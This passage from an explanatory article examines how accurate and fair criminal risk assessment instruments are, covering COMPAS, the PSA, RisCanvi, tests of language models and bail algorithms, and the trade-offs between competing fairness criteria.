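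Selection may affect the measured likelihood ratio as well as the base rate. A judge who releases a flagged defendant may have a good reason, such as a serious illness that isn't part of the score. Flagged people in the released group would then be safer than flagged people in general, and the instrument would look worse than it is. Nobody can measure the size of this effect from the released defendants alone.

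### Does a group's rate apply to one person?

All these figures describe groups, but a court has to decide about one person. In 2007 the psychologists Hart, Michie and Cooke argued that actuarial instruments fail when group results are applied to an individual. In the fifth category of the VRAG, which they used as an example, 41 of 116 people (35%) were violent again, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44%. To get a margin of error for an individual, they put a sample size of one into the same formula, and the interval widened to between 3% and 91%. They concluded that such wide margins made the results "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

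Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, defended the question on the grounds that officials use these instruments to make life-and-death decisions about individuals. That is a good reason to ask it, but their calculation doesn't answer it. To get the wide interval, they assumed a 35% reoffending rate in a sample of one person, which is impossible. Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, objected that the formula is meaningless when the estimate comes from a larger sample. Imrey and Dawid add that the formula is unreliable for a single person even when the result is possible. If the true risk is 20%, the supposed 95% interval contains it only 80% of the time.

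Imrey and Dawid's deeper objection is that follow-up data cannot distinguish a population in which everyone has a 60% chance of being violent from one in which 60% of people are certain to be violent and the rest are certain not to be. If researchers follow two people chosen at random from either population, the chance that both are violent is 36%, that only one is violent 48%, and that neither is 16%. Following more people would not help, because each person supplies only one outcome.

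A 12% rate of violence among the 101 flagged defendants could mean that each has a 12% chance of being violent, or that 12 are certain to be violent and 89 certain not to be. Doctors can estimate one patient's risk of migraine by tracking that patient for many weeks, but courts will not repeatedly release a defendant to measure how often he is violent. Without repeated observations or further assumptions, we can't calculate a statistical interval for his individual risk. An instrument can only estimate what Imrey and Dawid call an "individualized" risk, which is the rate among people who resemble him on the items it records.

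Hart and his colleagues also argued that the group intervals overlap so much that the VRAG's nine categories amount to only three. Imrey and Dawid recalculated the intervals using the steady rise in violence from one category to the next, instead of treating each category separately. The interval for the fifth category narrowed to between 27% and 35%, and the same test now distinguished five categories. Larger samples would narrow the intervals further.

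Another version of the individual objection still holds. Imrey and Dawid accept that two instruments can classify the same man differently, and that there may be no objective reason to prefer one of them. His stated risk then depends partly on which instrument the court uses. They also accept that people may reasonably object to judging someone by other people's records, and they take no position on how far courts should rely on these instruments.

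### A probability is not a forecast

Defenders of actuarial instruments can also object to calling a flag "wrong". Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, argues that these instruments are meant to provide a probability to guide decisions made before the outcome is known, not to forecast whether a person will be violent.

Mossman takes up an example from Hart and his colleagues, in which a player wins unless the next card is a diamond. They gave the chance of winning a single deal as 75%, with a margin of error from 12% to 99%. Mossman replies that the chance is 75% because the player knows what is in the deck. The player can't be confident of winning, but he knows that a ticket paying one dollar for a win is worth 75 cents. Similarly, a stated risk of 12% is wrong if the rate among many such defendants turns out to be well above or below 12%, not if one particular defendant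 stays out of trouble.

This argument defends a percentage well but does little to defend a label. The PSA's violence flag is either present or absent, and a judge could easily take its presence to mean that violence is more likely than not. Pollanen recommends printing a plain warning on risk reports used for detention. With a base rate of 3% and a likelihood ratio of 4, the warning would be that the flag is correct about one time in nine.

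The judge still has to detain the defendant or release him. Mossman and Sellke accept that any threshold for confinement will produce false positives and false negatives. They argue that once a society has chosen a threshold on legal and ethical grounds, it makes sense to apply it to the best estimate of a person's risk, even when the margin of error spans the threshold. Mossman sympathizes with readers who dislike confining people on the principles of rational betting, but he considers their objection moral or legal rather than mathematical.

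His defence also depends on using figures from the right population. He imagines two sisters betting on pennies drawn from nine jars, each with a different share of coins from the Denver mint. Past draws help them set a fair price only if they know which jar the next penny comes from. Reoffending rates for the same score also differ between places, so a court can easily use figures from the wrong place. A judge who applied Broward's reported 47% to a flagged defendant in a county with a 3% base rate would overstate the risk about fourfold.

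## Can machine learning, more data or human judgement predict better?

Even when a court uses figures from the right population, its risk assessment instrument has an AUC of only about 0.7. People who want better predictions usually suggest experienced judgement, newer algorithms or more data.

Psychologists began comparing judgement with formulas long before anyone used machine learning. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and a statistical rule had predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training, recovery from psychosis and parole violation. The rule roughly matched or beat the clinicians in all but one. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in 2000 and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas were substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6%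 to 16%. Clinicians did relatively badly when the evidence included an interview, which counts against the idea that a judge learns a lot from meeting the defendant.

Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 41 studies in 2006 and also favoured formulas. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports that they called formulas "clearly superior" for predicting violence and other crime. Viljoen and colleagues agreed in their 2025 review, described earlier.

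A formula's main advantage is that it is consistent, giving a past conviction the same weight in every case. Meehl allowed for exceptions, like the rare factors discussed in the first section. For example, a formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict better.

### Untrained people against COMPAS

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) reported that online workers predicted reoffending almost as accurately as COMPAS (62% against 65%), which was surprising given this record. Dressel and Farid paid 400 workers to read 50 short descriptions each, all of real defendants from Broward County. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and past adult and juvenile offences, and the workers predicted whether the defendant would offend again within two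 years. A simple model that used only age and the number of past convictions also came close to the accuracy of COMPAS, which had 137 features by Dressel and Farid's count.

Answering "no" for everyone would have been right 52% of the time, so the workers' accuracy was not impressive. The result is more damaging to COMPAS, because its long questionnaire seems to have added little to two facts that a court clerk could look up.

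Lin and colleagues suspected that the design had helped the workers. After each answer, the original study told them whether they had been right, which judges rarely learn. The descriptions contained only a few facts, all of them relevant. And nearly half the defendants reoffended, so people who expect a lot of reoffending would not be far wrong. (That balance came partly from the extra reoffenders that Barenstein found in ProPublica's data.)

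To test these explanations, the team collected 32,250 predictions from 645 online participants, using four sets of cases. Only some participants received feedback. Two of the sets came from places that use the LSI-R, and for those sets some participants saw ten additional risk factors, such as work history and drug use. The table shows the share of correct predictions on the two COMPAS sets. The last column shows the share that would be correct if every prediction were "no", calculated from the base rate.

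| Outcome | Base rate | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS | "No" for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% | 52% |
| New arrest for violence | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

In the first row, the team reproduced the 2018 result almost exactly. In the second, people without feedback did far worse than COMPAS because they predicted too much violence, even though the researchers repeatedly told them the base rate. COMPAS did no better than predicting "no" for everyone, so its 89% doesn't show that it could identify violent people.

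The rankings are better evidence. In one LSI-R dataset, 9% of people went back to prison or jail. Participants who saw the full list of risk factors, but got no feedback, ranked everyone by risk. The half they ranked riskiest included 58% of those who went back, compared with about 50% for a random half. The riskiest half included 74% when ranked by the LSI-R and 80% when ranked by a model the researchers fitted to the same risk factors. The extra risk factors improved the model's ranking but made little difference to the participants'.

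Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could record judges' estimates and later tell them what happened. This would probably reduce overprediction, but they expect judges' ranking of people to be harder to improve. Their participants were laypeople reading tidy summaries, so the experiment doesn't measure how well judges predict from real files, which may contain both useful details and distractions. Scientific American reported that researchers from an earlier study contested the results, though neither side claimed that people or algorithms were close to perfect.

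### Newer algorithms and language models

Most instruments in use still rely on older statistical methods. In *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found only one real-world use of advanced machine learning to predict crime risk, by Pennsylvania's parole board. The board uses a "random forest", which combines many decision trees.

The evidence that machine learning predicts better than older methods has been described as mixed. One likely reason is that machine learning helps most with images, sound and text, where many measurements interact in complicated ways. A criminal record contains relatively few facts, and most of them simply raise or lower the risk. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) cites 2023 research in which simple models, some short enough to print on one page, matched complex ones on data from Florida and Kentucky. The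 simple models also beat COMPAS, but models trained in one jurisdiction did not work well in another.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained on a vast amount of text, including research on reoffending. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, tested three of them on the same 1,000 defendants that Dressel and Farid had used. None did better than the online workers or COMPAS, and all three predicted too much reoffending. Their predictions matched the workers' about 85% of the time but matched those of COMPAS less than 70% of the time. Attaching a photograph changed the models' predictions, even when it was a placeholder with no information about the defendant.

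Chun, Elkins and Lee (2026), in *AgenticSimLaw*, used survey data on 1,412 young Americans, of whom 28% had a new arrest within three years. Predicting "no" for everyone would therefore be right 72% of the time. The best conventional model was right 76% of the time, and the highest AUC was 0.66. The best score among the small language models in the main comparison was 77%, but on only 150 cases, so its lead over predicting "no" for everyone could easily be due to chance. Four commercial models scored between 34% and 71%, and one reached 71% by answering "no" every time. Chun and colleagues also staged mock trials in which a model argued as prosecutor and defence lawyer and then ruled as judge. This used more than ten times as much text per case and hardly improved on the best simple prompts. The models in both studies were small or are now out of date, so we can't infer much about the strongest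 current systems.

New information may help more than a new way of processing the same facts. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), ordinary facts about defendants predicted little about reoffending, and adding a language model's predictions did not help. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) found useful signals in messages between residents of a low-security facility. The researchers had few other facts about the residents, so the messages might add less to a full criminal history, and using them means reading people's correspondence.

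### Comparing an algorithm with a judge

When a judge jails a man whom an algorithm would have released, nobody can observe whether the algorithm was right. This is the selective labels problem. Researchers could assume he would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, but the judge may have jailed him for a reason the record leaves out, such as a threat he made in court.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way around this in their 2018 study of 758,027 bail cases in New York City. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and remove the ten the algorithm rates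 riskiest, as if it would have jailed them. If five of those ten had missed court, 13 of the remaining 80 did. The algorithm has then released as many people as the strict judge, and two fewer of them missed court. The researchers know the outcome for all 80 because the lenient judge released them.

The study found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they were lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and harsh with low-risk people facing serious ones.

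Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following the algorithm could reduce "crime" by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more "crime". By "crime" they mainly meant failing to appear in court, so these figures are much weaker evidence about preventing violence than they appear to be.

The estimates also depend on several assumptions:

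- Lenient judges must be no better than strict ones at spotting facts outside the record. Otherwise the algorithm, which starts with the people they released, gets credit for their skill.
- Some defendants would be jailed by even the most lenient judges, so the researchers had to guess how they would have behaved. They tried several assumptions about how much riskier these people were than their records suggested.
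- Judges must have been trying to prevent the same outcomes the algorithm predicts. New York law helped here because it limited bail decisions to a narrow question, chiefly whether the defendant would return to court. The gains also held up when the researchers allowed for judges wanting to spare people with jobs or families.
- Someone must follow the algorithm, and judges often don't follow the scores they receive.

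Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what judges wanted. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using an algorithm only where judges made these mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to judges. Whether the algorithm should replace judges in every decision depended on how one weighed jail against misconduct.

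These results apply to algorithms built for research, and a standard instrument may do worse. In 2025 Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the PSA's recommendations with the decisions of judges who had not seen them. The recommendations contained more errors about reoffending, including more false positives, so judges who followed them would have imposed cash bail more often than necessary.

A new model can have a version of the same problem, because past decisions affect the outcomes in its data. A child who received help after an investigation may do well and so look "low risk", even though she would have been in danger without the help. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 language models to write prediction code for settings like this one. Without a hint, the six older models never dealt with the problem in the child-welfare and health-care tasks.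 The five newer ones did so in 23% of their child-welfare answers and 2% of their health-care answers. Models often described the problem in their explanations but wrote code that didn't account for it. With full instructions, nearly all the answers were right.

### Is there a ceiling?

Forecasting competitions are a good test of whether better methods would improve predictions, because many teams work on the same data and the organisers withhold the outcomes to be predicted. In 2021 the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, ran one on people released on parole in Georgia. Contestants received records with outcomes for about 18,000 people and estimated the chance of a new arrest for about 7,800 others. The first round covered the first year after release. Later rounds covered the second and third years and added information from supervision, such as drug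 tests and employment.

The institute judged entries by the Brier score, on which lower is better. About 30% of the parolees had a new arrest in the first year, so giving everyone a 30% chance would score about 0.21. The best entries for men scored roughly 0.19, an improvement of about a tenth. Giovanni Circo and Andrew Wheeler, whose team placed highly, reported that the types of model they tried performed very similarly.

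The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, had far richer data but was not about crime. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth and had collected almost 13,000 variables on them by the time the child was nine. The organisers asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen, using a measure on which 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction.

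The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple regression with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. Errors depended far more on the family than on the method, and nearly every team predicted the same families badly.

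Neither competition proves that accuracy has a fixed ceiling. A few thousand families is a small sample for learning which of 13,000 variables matter, and the complex methods might have done better with a larger one. But if dozens of skilled teams barely beat a simple model, another algorithm applied to the same records will probably not help much. The remaining errors might persist for at least three reasons, each with a different remedy.

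Some relevant facts exist when the assessor makes the prediction but are missing from the data. A prisoner may already intend to return to a violent partner, or may have a job waiting that nobody recorded. Better records or interviews could reduce the resulting errors, but they would cost money and intrude on privacy.

The outcome data also contain mistakes. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people commit a new crime but police catch only half of them, at random. An instrument that correctly identified all 400 would have a measured PPV of only 50%, because 200 of its correct flags would be counted as false positives. Its measured AUC would be about 0.88, so missed crimes alone would not lower a perfect instrument's score to the usual 0.7 in this example. Better measurement of offending would correct these figures even if the instrument stayed the same.

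Other causes of offending happen after the assessment. A person may lose a job or meet an old friend months later, or happen to be in a bar when a fight starts. No record made on the day of release contains these events, and some may depend on chance. Reassessing people later can account for what has happened since, but doesn't help a judge who has to decide now. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the errors of criminal justice instruments, so we can't say how far above 0.7 they could score.

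### More data, and 78 versions of one instrument

Singh and Castillo tested whether more data would improve predictions with RisCanvi, the risk assessment instrument used in Catalan prisons. They wrote a program that applies the legal definition of reoffending, which is a new prison sentence for a crime committed within five years of release. This gave them outcomes for 17,542 releases, about 17 times as many as were used to build the current model. They used the earlier releases to train a simple points scale and CatBoost, a more complex method based on decision trees, and tested both on 1,881 people released in 2019.

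Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 50%. The first row is calculated from the 29% base rate. The last row uses a rule explained below.

| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Reoffenders missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" for everyone | 71% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| RisCanvi | 72% | 55% | 84% | 5% |
| CatBoost | 64% | 71% | 12% | 47% |
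| Simple points scale | 65% | 70% | 17% | 43% |
| Lowest of many scores | 71% | 71% | 31% | 28% |

The simple scale did about as well as CatBoost, which supports the view that complexity adds little. Both found far more reoffenders than RisCanvi, but they also flagged almost half the people who did not reoffend. Part of their gain in balanced accuracy therefore comes from a lower cut-off. If the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders followed bell curves of equal width, moving RisCanvi's cut-off would raise its balanced accuracy to about 62%, accounting for roughly half of the new models' gain. The rest suggests that the new models rank people better.

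Singh and Castillo then asked whether it matters which good model a prison chooses. Model multiplicity means that several models can be about equally accurate and still classify the same person differently. The researchers collected 78 points scales with training error within one percentage point of the best they had found and similar error rates across groups. Some items had a lot of weight in some scales and almost none in others.

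Two randomly chosen models agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time. All 78 gave the same answer for about 70% of people, and the disagreements were mostly about people near the cut-off. If 78 models are each right 65% of the time but make their mistakes about different people, two of them may agree only about 54% of the time. Here, as in the Fragile Families Challenge, different models tended to be wrong about the same people.

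For the other 30%, the label depended on which model the researchers happened to pick. A prisoner in this group could be "high risk" under one scale and not under another that was just as accurate, and he would have no way of knowing. Imrey and Dawid made a similar point about pairs of different instruments, but these models all used the same data and the same list of items. Earlier studies found more disagreement on other data, including COMPAS's. Singh and Castillo think their stricter requirements may have ruled out some of the models that would have disagreed. They also searched only among simple points scales, so the number of people whose label could change may be higher.

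Singh and Castillo propose resolving disagreements between models in the prisoner's favour by giving each person the lowest score that any model produces. This reduced the false positive rate from 43% with the single points scale to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Part of the benefit probably comes from correcting a bias in the training data. For releases between 2015 and 2018, the data included only people who had reoffended, because a person could count as a non-reoffender only after five years, which had not yet passed. Singh and Castillo argue that any system trained on recent releases will have this problem.

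## Do the errors fall equally on different groups?

The error rates given so far cover everyone an instrument scored, so they can hide large differences between groups. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS's errors differed greatly between Black and white defendants. In the dispute that followed, researchers proved that several reasonable tests of fairness usually can't all be met at once.

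### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people whom the Broward County Sheriff's Office had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. Its reporters matched these people to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. The scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated a score of 5 or more ("medium" or "high") as a flag. The rates below come from their counts for 6,150 Black and white defendants.

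| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share of reoffenders missed) | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| Share of unflagged people who reoffended | 35% | 29% |

COMPAS flagged Black defendants who did not reoffend nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Among people who did reoffend, it failed to flag a far larger share of white defendants. When only "high" scores counted as flags, the gap in false positive rates widened to three to one (16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants). For the separate violence score, the gap was two to one.

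Northpointe, the developer, replied that a flag meant much the same thing for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls this test predictive parity, which requires flagged people to reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. COMPAS came close to passing, with PPVs of 63% and 59%. Other critics of ProPublica tested calibration by comparing reoffending rates at each score, and found that COMPAS passed. The small remaining differences were in the opposite direction to the bias ProPublica reported, since Black defendants reoffended slightly more often than white defendants with the same label.

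The extra reoffenders that Barenstein found in ProPublica's files inflate the base rates and PPVs in this table, but they don't explain the racial gap in error rates.

### How both sides could be right

ProPublica started with the people who did not reoffend and counted how many COMPAS had flagged. Northpointe started with the flagged people and counted how many reoffended. These are the columns and rows of the first section's table, and an equation that Chouldechova derives connects them. With p for the base rate and s for the sensitivity,

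false positive rate = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV) × s

This is the odds formula from the section on rare violence, rearranged to give the false positive rate.

If an instrument has the same PPV and sensitivity in two groups, its false positive rate can differ between them only if their base rates differ. Suppose its PPV and sensitivity are both 60% in two invented groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
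|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 400 (40%) | 200 (20%) |
| Correct flags | 240 | 120 |
| Mistaken flags | 160 | 80 |
| Will not reoffend | 600 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 160 ÷ 600 = 27% | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% |

The same share of flagged people reoffend in both groups, and the instrument flags the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people who don't reoffend are more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged if they are in Group A. Group A has more reoffenders, so it gets more correct flags and more mistaken ones, and the mistaken flags are divided among fewer people who don't reoffend.

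The same equation shows where the Broward gap comes from. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and sensitivity for Black defendants as for white ones, the difference in base rates alone would have produced a false positive rate of 38% for Black defendants, compared with 23% for white defendants. The rest of the gap comes from the higher sensitivity for Black defendants, partly offset by the slightly higher PPV for them. The equation doesn't explain why the recorded base rates differ.

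Chouldechova shows how the gap in false positive rates would affect sentences if every flagged person got a longer one. Harmless Black defendants would get more extra time on average than harmless white defendants, and the difference would equal the added time multiplied by the gap. If a flag added ten months, the difference would be about two months at the Broward rates. If a flag brought help instead of punishment, the same gap would mean that more harmless Black defendants received help they didn't need, which is a much less serious problem.

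Differences in criminal record explain only part of the gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

Neither equal false positive rates nor calibration is enough to show that an instrument is fair. Suppose police start arresting another 200 people from Group A for trivial offences, and none of them is flagged or reoffends. The group's false positive rate falls from 27% to 20%, but this doesn't help anyone who was wrongly flagged. Similarly, an instrument that gave everyone in Group A a risk of 40% and everyone in Group B a risk of 20%, matching each group's reoffending rate, would be perfectly calibrated even though it used no information about people except their group.

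### When does the conflict disappear?

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability, without assuming any cut-off. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in either group with a stated risk of 30%, 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
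- Balance for the negative class: people who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

An instrument can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of people who will reoffend and y the average score of people who will not. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate, so p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, or

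y = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × (1 − x)

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when x is 1 and y is 0, meaning every reoffender scores 100% and everyone else scores zero.

An instrument can meet all three conditions when the groups have equal base rates, but a badly built one could still treat the groups differently. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even nearly meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

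Chouldechova's equation allows one more exception for a simple flag. If everyone flagged reoffends, the PPV is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, even if the instrument misses most reoffenders. No instrument described so far comes close to this outside a tiny sample.

The theorem applies to any way of assigning risk, including a judge's private estimate. It doesn't determine which condition a court should give up. There is a good case for calibration, because without it the same score can mean different risks in two groups, and a judge who knows this has a reason to treat their members differently. The balance conditions matter to a harmless defendant, who has done nothing to deserve a higher score than a harmless defendant from another group.

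### What does an arrest measure?

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute treated a new arrest as a new offence. Chouldechova warns that this could make either side's findings misleading, since police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, according to the FBI. Missed crimes matter more for comparing groups when police miss a larger share in some groups than in others. The chance that police learn of a crime does vary with race, sex and age, according to research cited in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026).

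Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in each of two groups commit a new offence, and police arrest 300 in the first group and 200 in the second. The groups reoffend at the same rate, but their recorded base rates are 30% and 20%. An instrument perfectly calibrated to arrests will rate the first group as more dangerous, and an audit that also uses arrests won't reveal the problem. Equalizing error rates on the same data wouldn't reliably help, because some people counted as false positives did reoffend but were not arrested.

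The size and direction of this distortion depend on the offence. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites ample evidence that racial minorities in the United States face a higher risk of arrest for crimes that police go looking for, such as drug and traffic offences. Arrest data for these crimes will tend to exaggerate how often Black people reoffend compared with white people.

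Police have less discretion with violent crime, where they usually respond to a report. Fogliato and colleagues examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. All involved one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. After adjusting for state, they found that police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, police generally arrested white offenders at higher rates. Arrest data on these crimes could therefore understate reoffending by Black people.

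Much of this pattern came from lower arrest rates in places where a larger share of offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into solving less serious violent crimes against Black victims, or that residents who have long experienced discriminatory policing may be less willing to cooperate. Neither explanation would mean that Black communities are treated leniently.

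These results have major limitations. They leave out unreported crimes, and the estimated effect of the offender's race changed direction depending on which incidents the researchers included. Arrest rates also varied widely by place and type of offence. An instrument that counts violent arrests could seriously underestimate the risk from people whose crimes rarely lead to arrest, such as sexual offenders, whatever their race.

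### The Surveillance Ceiling

Policing also affects the facts that go into a score. Someone who lives on a heavily patrolled street may have more arrests and pending charges than someone who behaves the same way elsewhere. Pollanen proves that, under certain assumptions, this lowers the highest PPV an instrument can reach for the more heavily policed group. He calls this limit the Surveillance Ceiling.

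The proof concerns an instrument that counts recorded risk markers, such as past arrests and missed hearings, and flags anyone who has enough of them. It assumes that:

- both groups commit violence at the same rate;
- people who will be violent have each marker equally often in both groups;
- people who will not be violent have each marker more often in the heavily policed group;
- having one marker does not make another more or less likely, once we know the person's group and whether he will be violent.

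Sensitivity is then the same in both groups, but the heavily policed group has more false positives and so a lower likelihood ratio. Pollanen illustrates this with ten markers, but relaxes the last assumption and lets them be moderately correlated. The last two rows apply the rates to 1,000 people in each group, of whom 30 will be violent.

| | Less policed group | More policed group |
|---|---|---|
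| Non-violent people with a given marker | 15% | 35% |
| Sensitivity | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| PPV at a 3% base rate | 64% | 11% |
| Correct flags | 19 | 19 |
| Mistaken flags | 11 | 144 |

Among harmless people, each marker is only 2.3 times as common in the second group as in the first, but mistaken flags are about 13 times as common. When each marker is uncommon, harmless people rarely have enough markers to be flagged. When every marker becomes moderately more common, many more of them do.

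The difference between 64% and 11% illustrates the mechanism but is not an estimate for any real instrument. A likelihood ratio of 56.7 is about ten times the top of Pollanen's range for current tools, and it exceeds the Likelihood Ratio Wall, which those tools fall far short of. If heavy policing also adds markers to the records of people who will be violent, sensitivity rises and the gap narrows. When Pollanen includes a modest increase of this kind, the PPV gap falls from about sixfold to fivefold.

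Pollanen then compares the theory with the Broward data. Black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors on average as white defendants, and their false positive rate for a "high" violence score was 2.9 times as high (14.2% against 4.9%). That fits the prediction that false positives rise faster than markers, but Pollanen acknowledges that the data don't show that surveillance is the cause.

That caution is justified because mistaken flags would rise faster than the average number of markers whatever the source of the extra markers, including real differences in past offending. The data also break the model's first two assumptions, that base rates and sensitivity are equal across groups. In ProPublica's violence file, the recorded base rate is about 14% for Black defendants and 9% for white defendants, so by Chouldechova's equation we would expect some gap even without any distortion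 from policing. When medium scores count as flags, sensitivity is 62% for Black defendants and 37% for white defendants.

The likelihood ratios are a more direct check because they don't depend on the base rate. At that cut-off they are 1.6 for Black defendants and 2.0 for white defendants. The direction agrees with the theory, but at a base rate of 3% these ratios would give PPVs of about 5% and 6%, well below 11% and 64%. The white figure is also imprecise, because it rests on only 206 people with a new violent arrest. A better test would compare people with similar conduct who live under different levels of policing, using a record of their conduct that doesn't depend on the police.

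### What can courts do, and what does it cost?

The most direct way to equalize error rates is to use a separate cut-off for each group, but a flag would then indicate a different level of risk in each group. If the instrument had a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 20% in both of the invented groups, its PPV would be 67% in Group A and 43% in Group B, so people in Group B would lose their liberty on weaker evidence. In the United States, cut-offs that openly depended on race would also face a constitutional challenge.

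Keeping the PPVs equal as well would be much worse for accuracy. Chouldechova calculates that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants in Broward to the white rate, with the same PPV for both groups, would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. She thinks it may be better to let the PPVs differ somewhat. Her equation would allow COMPAS to match the white error rates exactly for Black defendants if its PPV were about 70% for them and 59% for white defendants. But the equation only shows that those figures are consistent with one another, and COMPAS may not rank people well enough to reach them.

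Critics argue that fairness adjustments sacrifice public safety because courts would release some riskier people and detain some safer ones. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that these critics use rearrests to measure the loss. If arrests exaggerate the risk from Black defendants, a model adjusted for fairness could predict actual crime more accurately even if it predicts rearrest less accurately.

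This argument is logically sound but hard to prove in practice. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that no reliable figures exist on who commits crimes, so nobody can confirm that an adjusted model predicts crime better. Their argument is most plausible for drug offences. For robbery and assault, evidence from Fogliato and colleagues suggests that arrests may err in the other direction, so the adjustment could make the error larger.

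They also report that models like COMPAS add to the racial bias in the data. But they describe the Broward records as COMPAS's training data, when ProPublica assembled those records from scores COMPAS had already produced and from what defendants did afterwards. A model trained on the records may well amplify their bias, but we can't infer from this what Northpointe's model learned from its own training data.

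Another response is to remove inputs that are closely linked to race. Instruments generally leave out race itself, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that age is a proxy for it in American criminal data, because Black defendants tend to be younger. Removing age would cost a lot of accuracy, since it is one of the best predictors available, and criminal history would still carry some of the same information. (OxRec's use of neighbourhood and income, covered in the next section, raises a similar problem.)

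Leaving out a characteristic can also harm the group that the omission was supposed to protect. Women reoffend less than men with similar records, so an instrument that leaves out sex tends to overstate their risk. In Broward, women rated high risk reoffended much less often than men with the same rating, so COMPAS failed Northpointe's own kind of test when it was used to compare women and men. Northpointe had a separate version for women, but the county didn't use it.

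Courts could instead predict only serious violence, where police have less discretion over arrests. This would remove the drug and traffic arrests that probably distort the comparison most. But serious violence is rarer, so most flags would be wrong, and the inputs could still include old drug arrests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more trust in outcomes that depend less on police resources, such as missed hearings and broken parole conditions. Missed hearings are a good choice because the court records them directly. Parole violations are less convincing, since an officer who checks on someone every week will find more of them than one who checks every few months.

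Finally, a court could stop using scores, but the judge's own errors would remain. Experiments and studies of real cases have found evidence that judges and jurors favour members of their own group. In the New York bail study described earlier, the simulated algorithm also reduced racial disparities, though a standard instrument like COMPAS might not. Judges don't usually write down a probability for each defendant, so a county that dropped its scores would find it much harder to produce an error table like the one ProPublica made for COMPAS.

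## What happens when courts and probation services use the scores?

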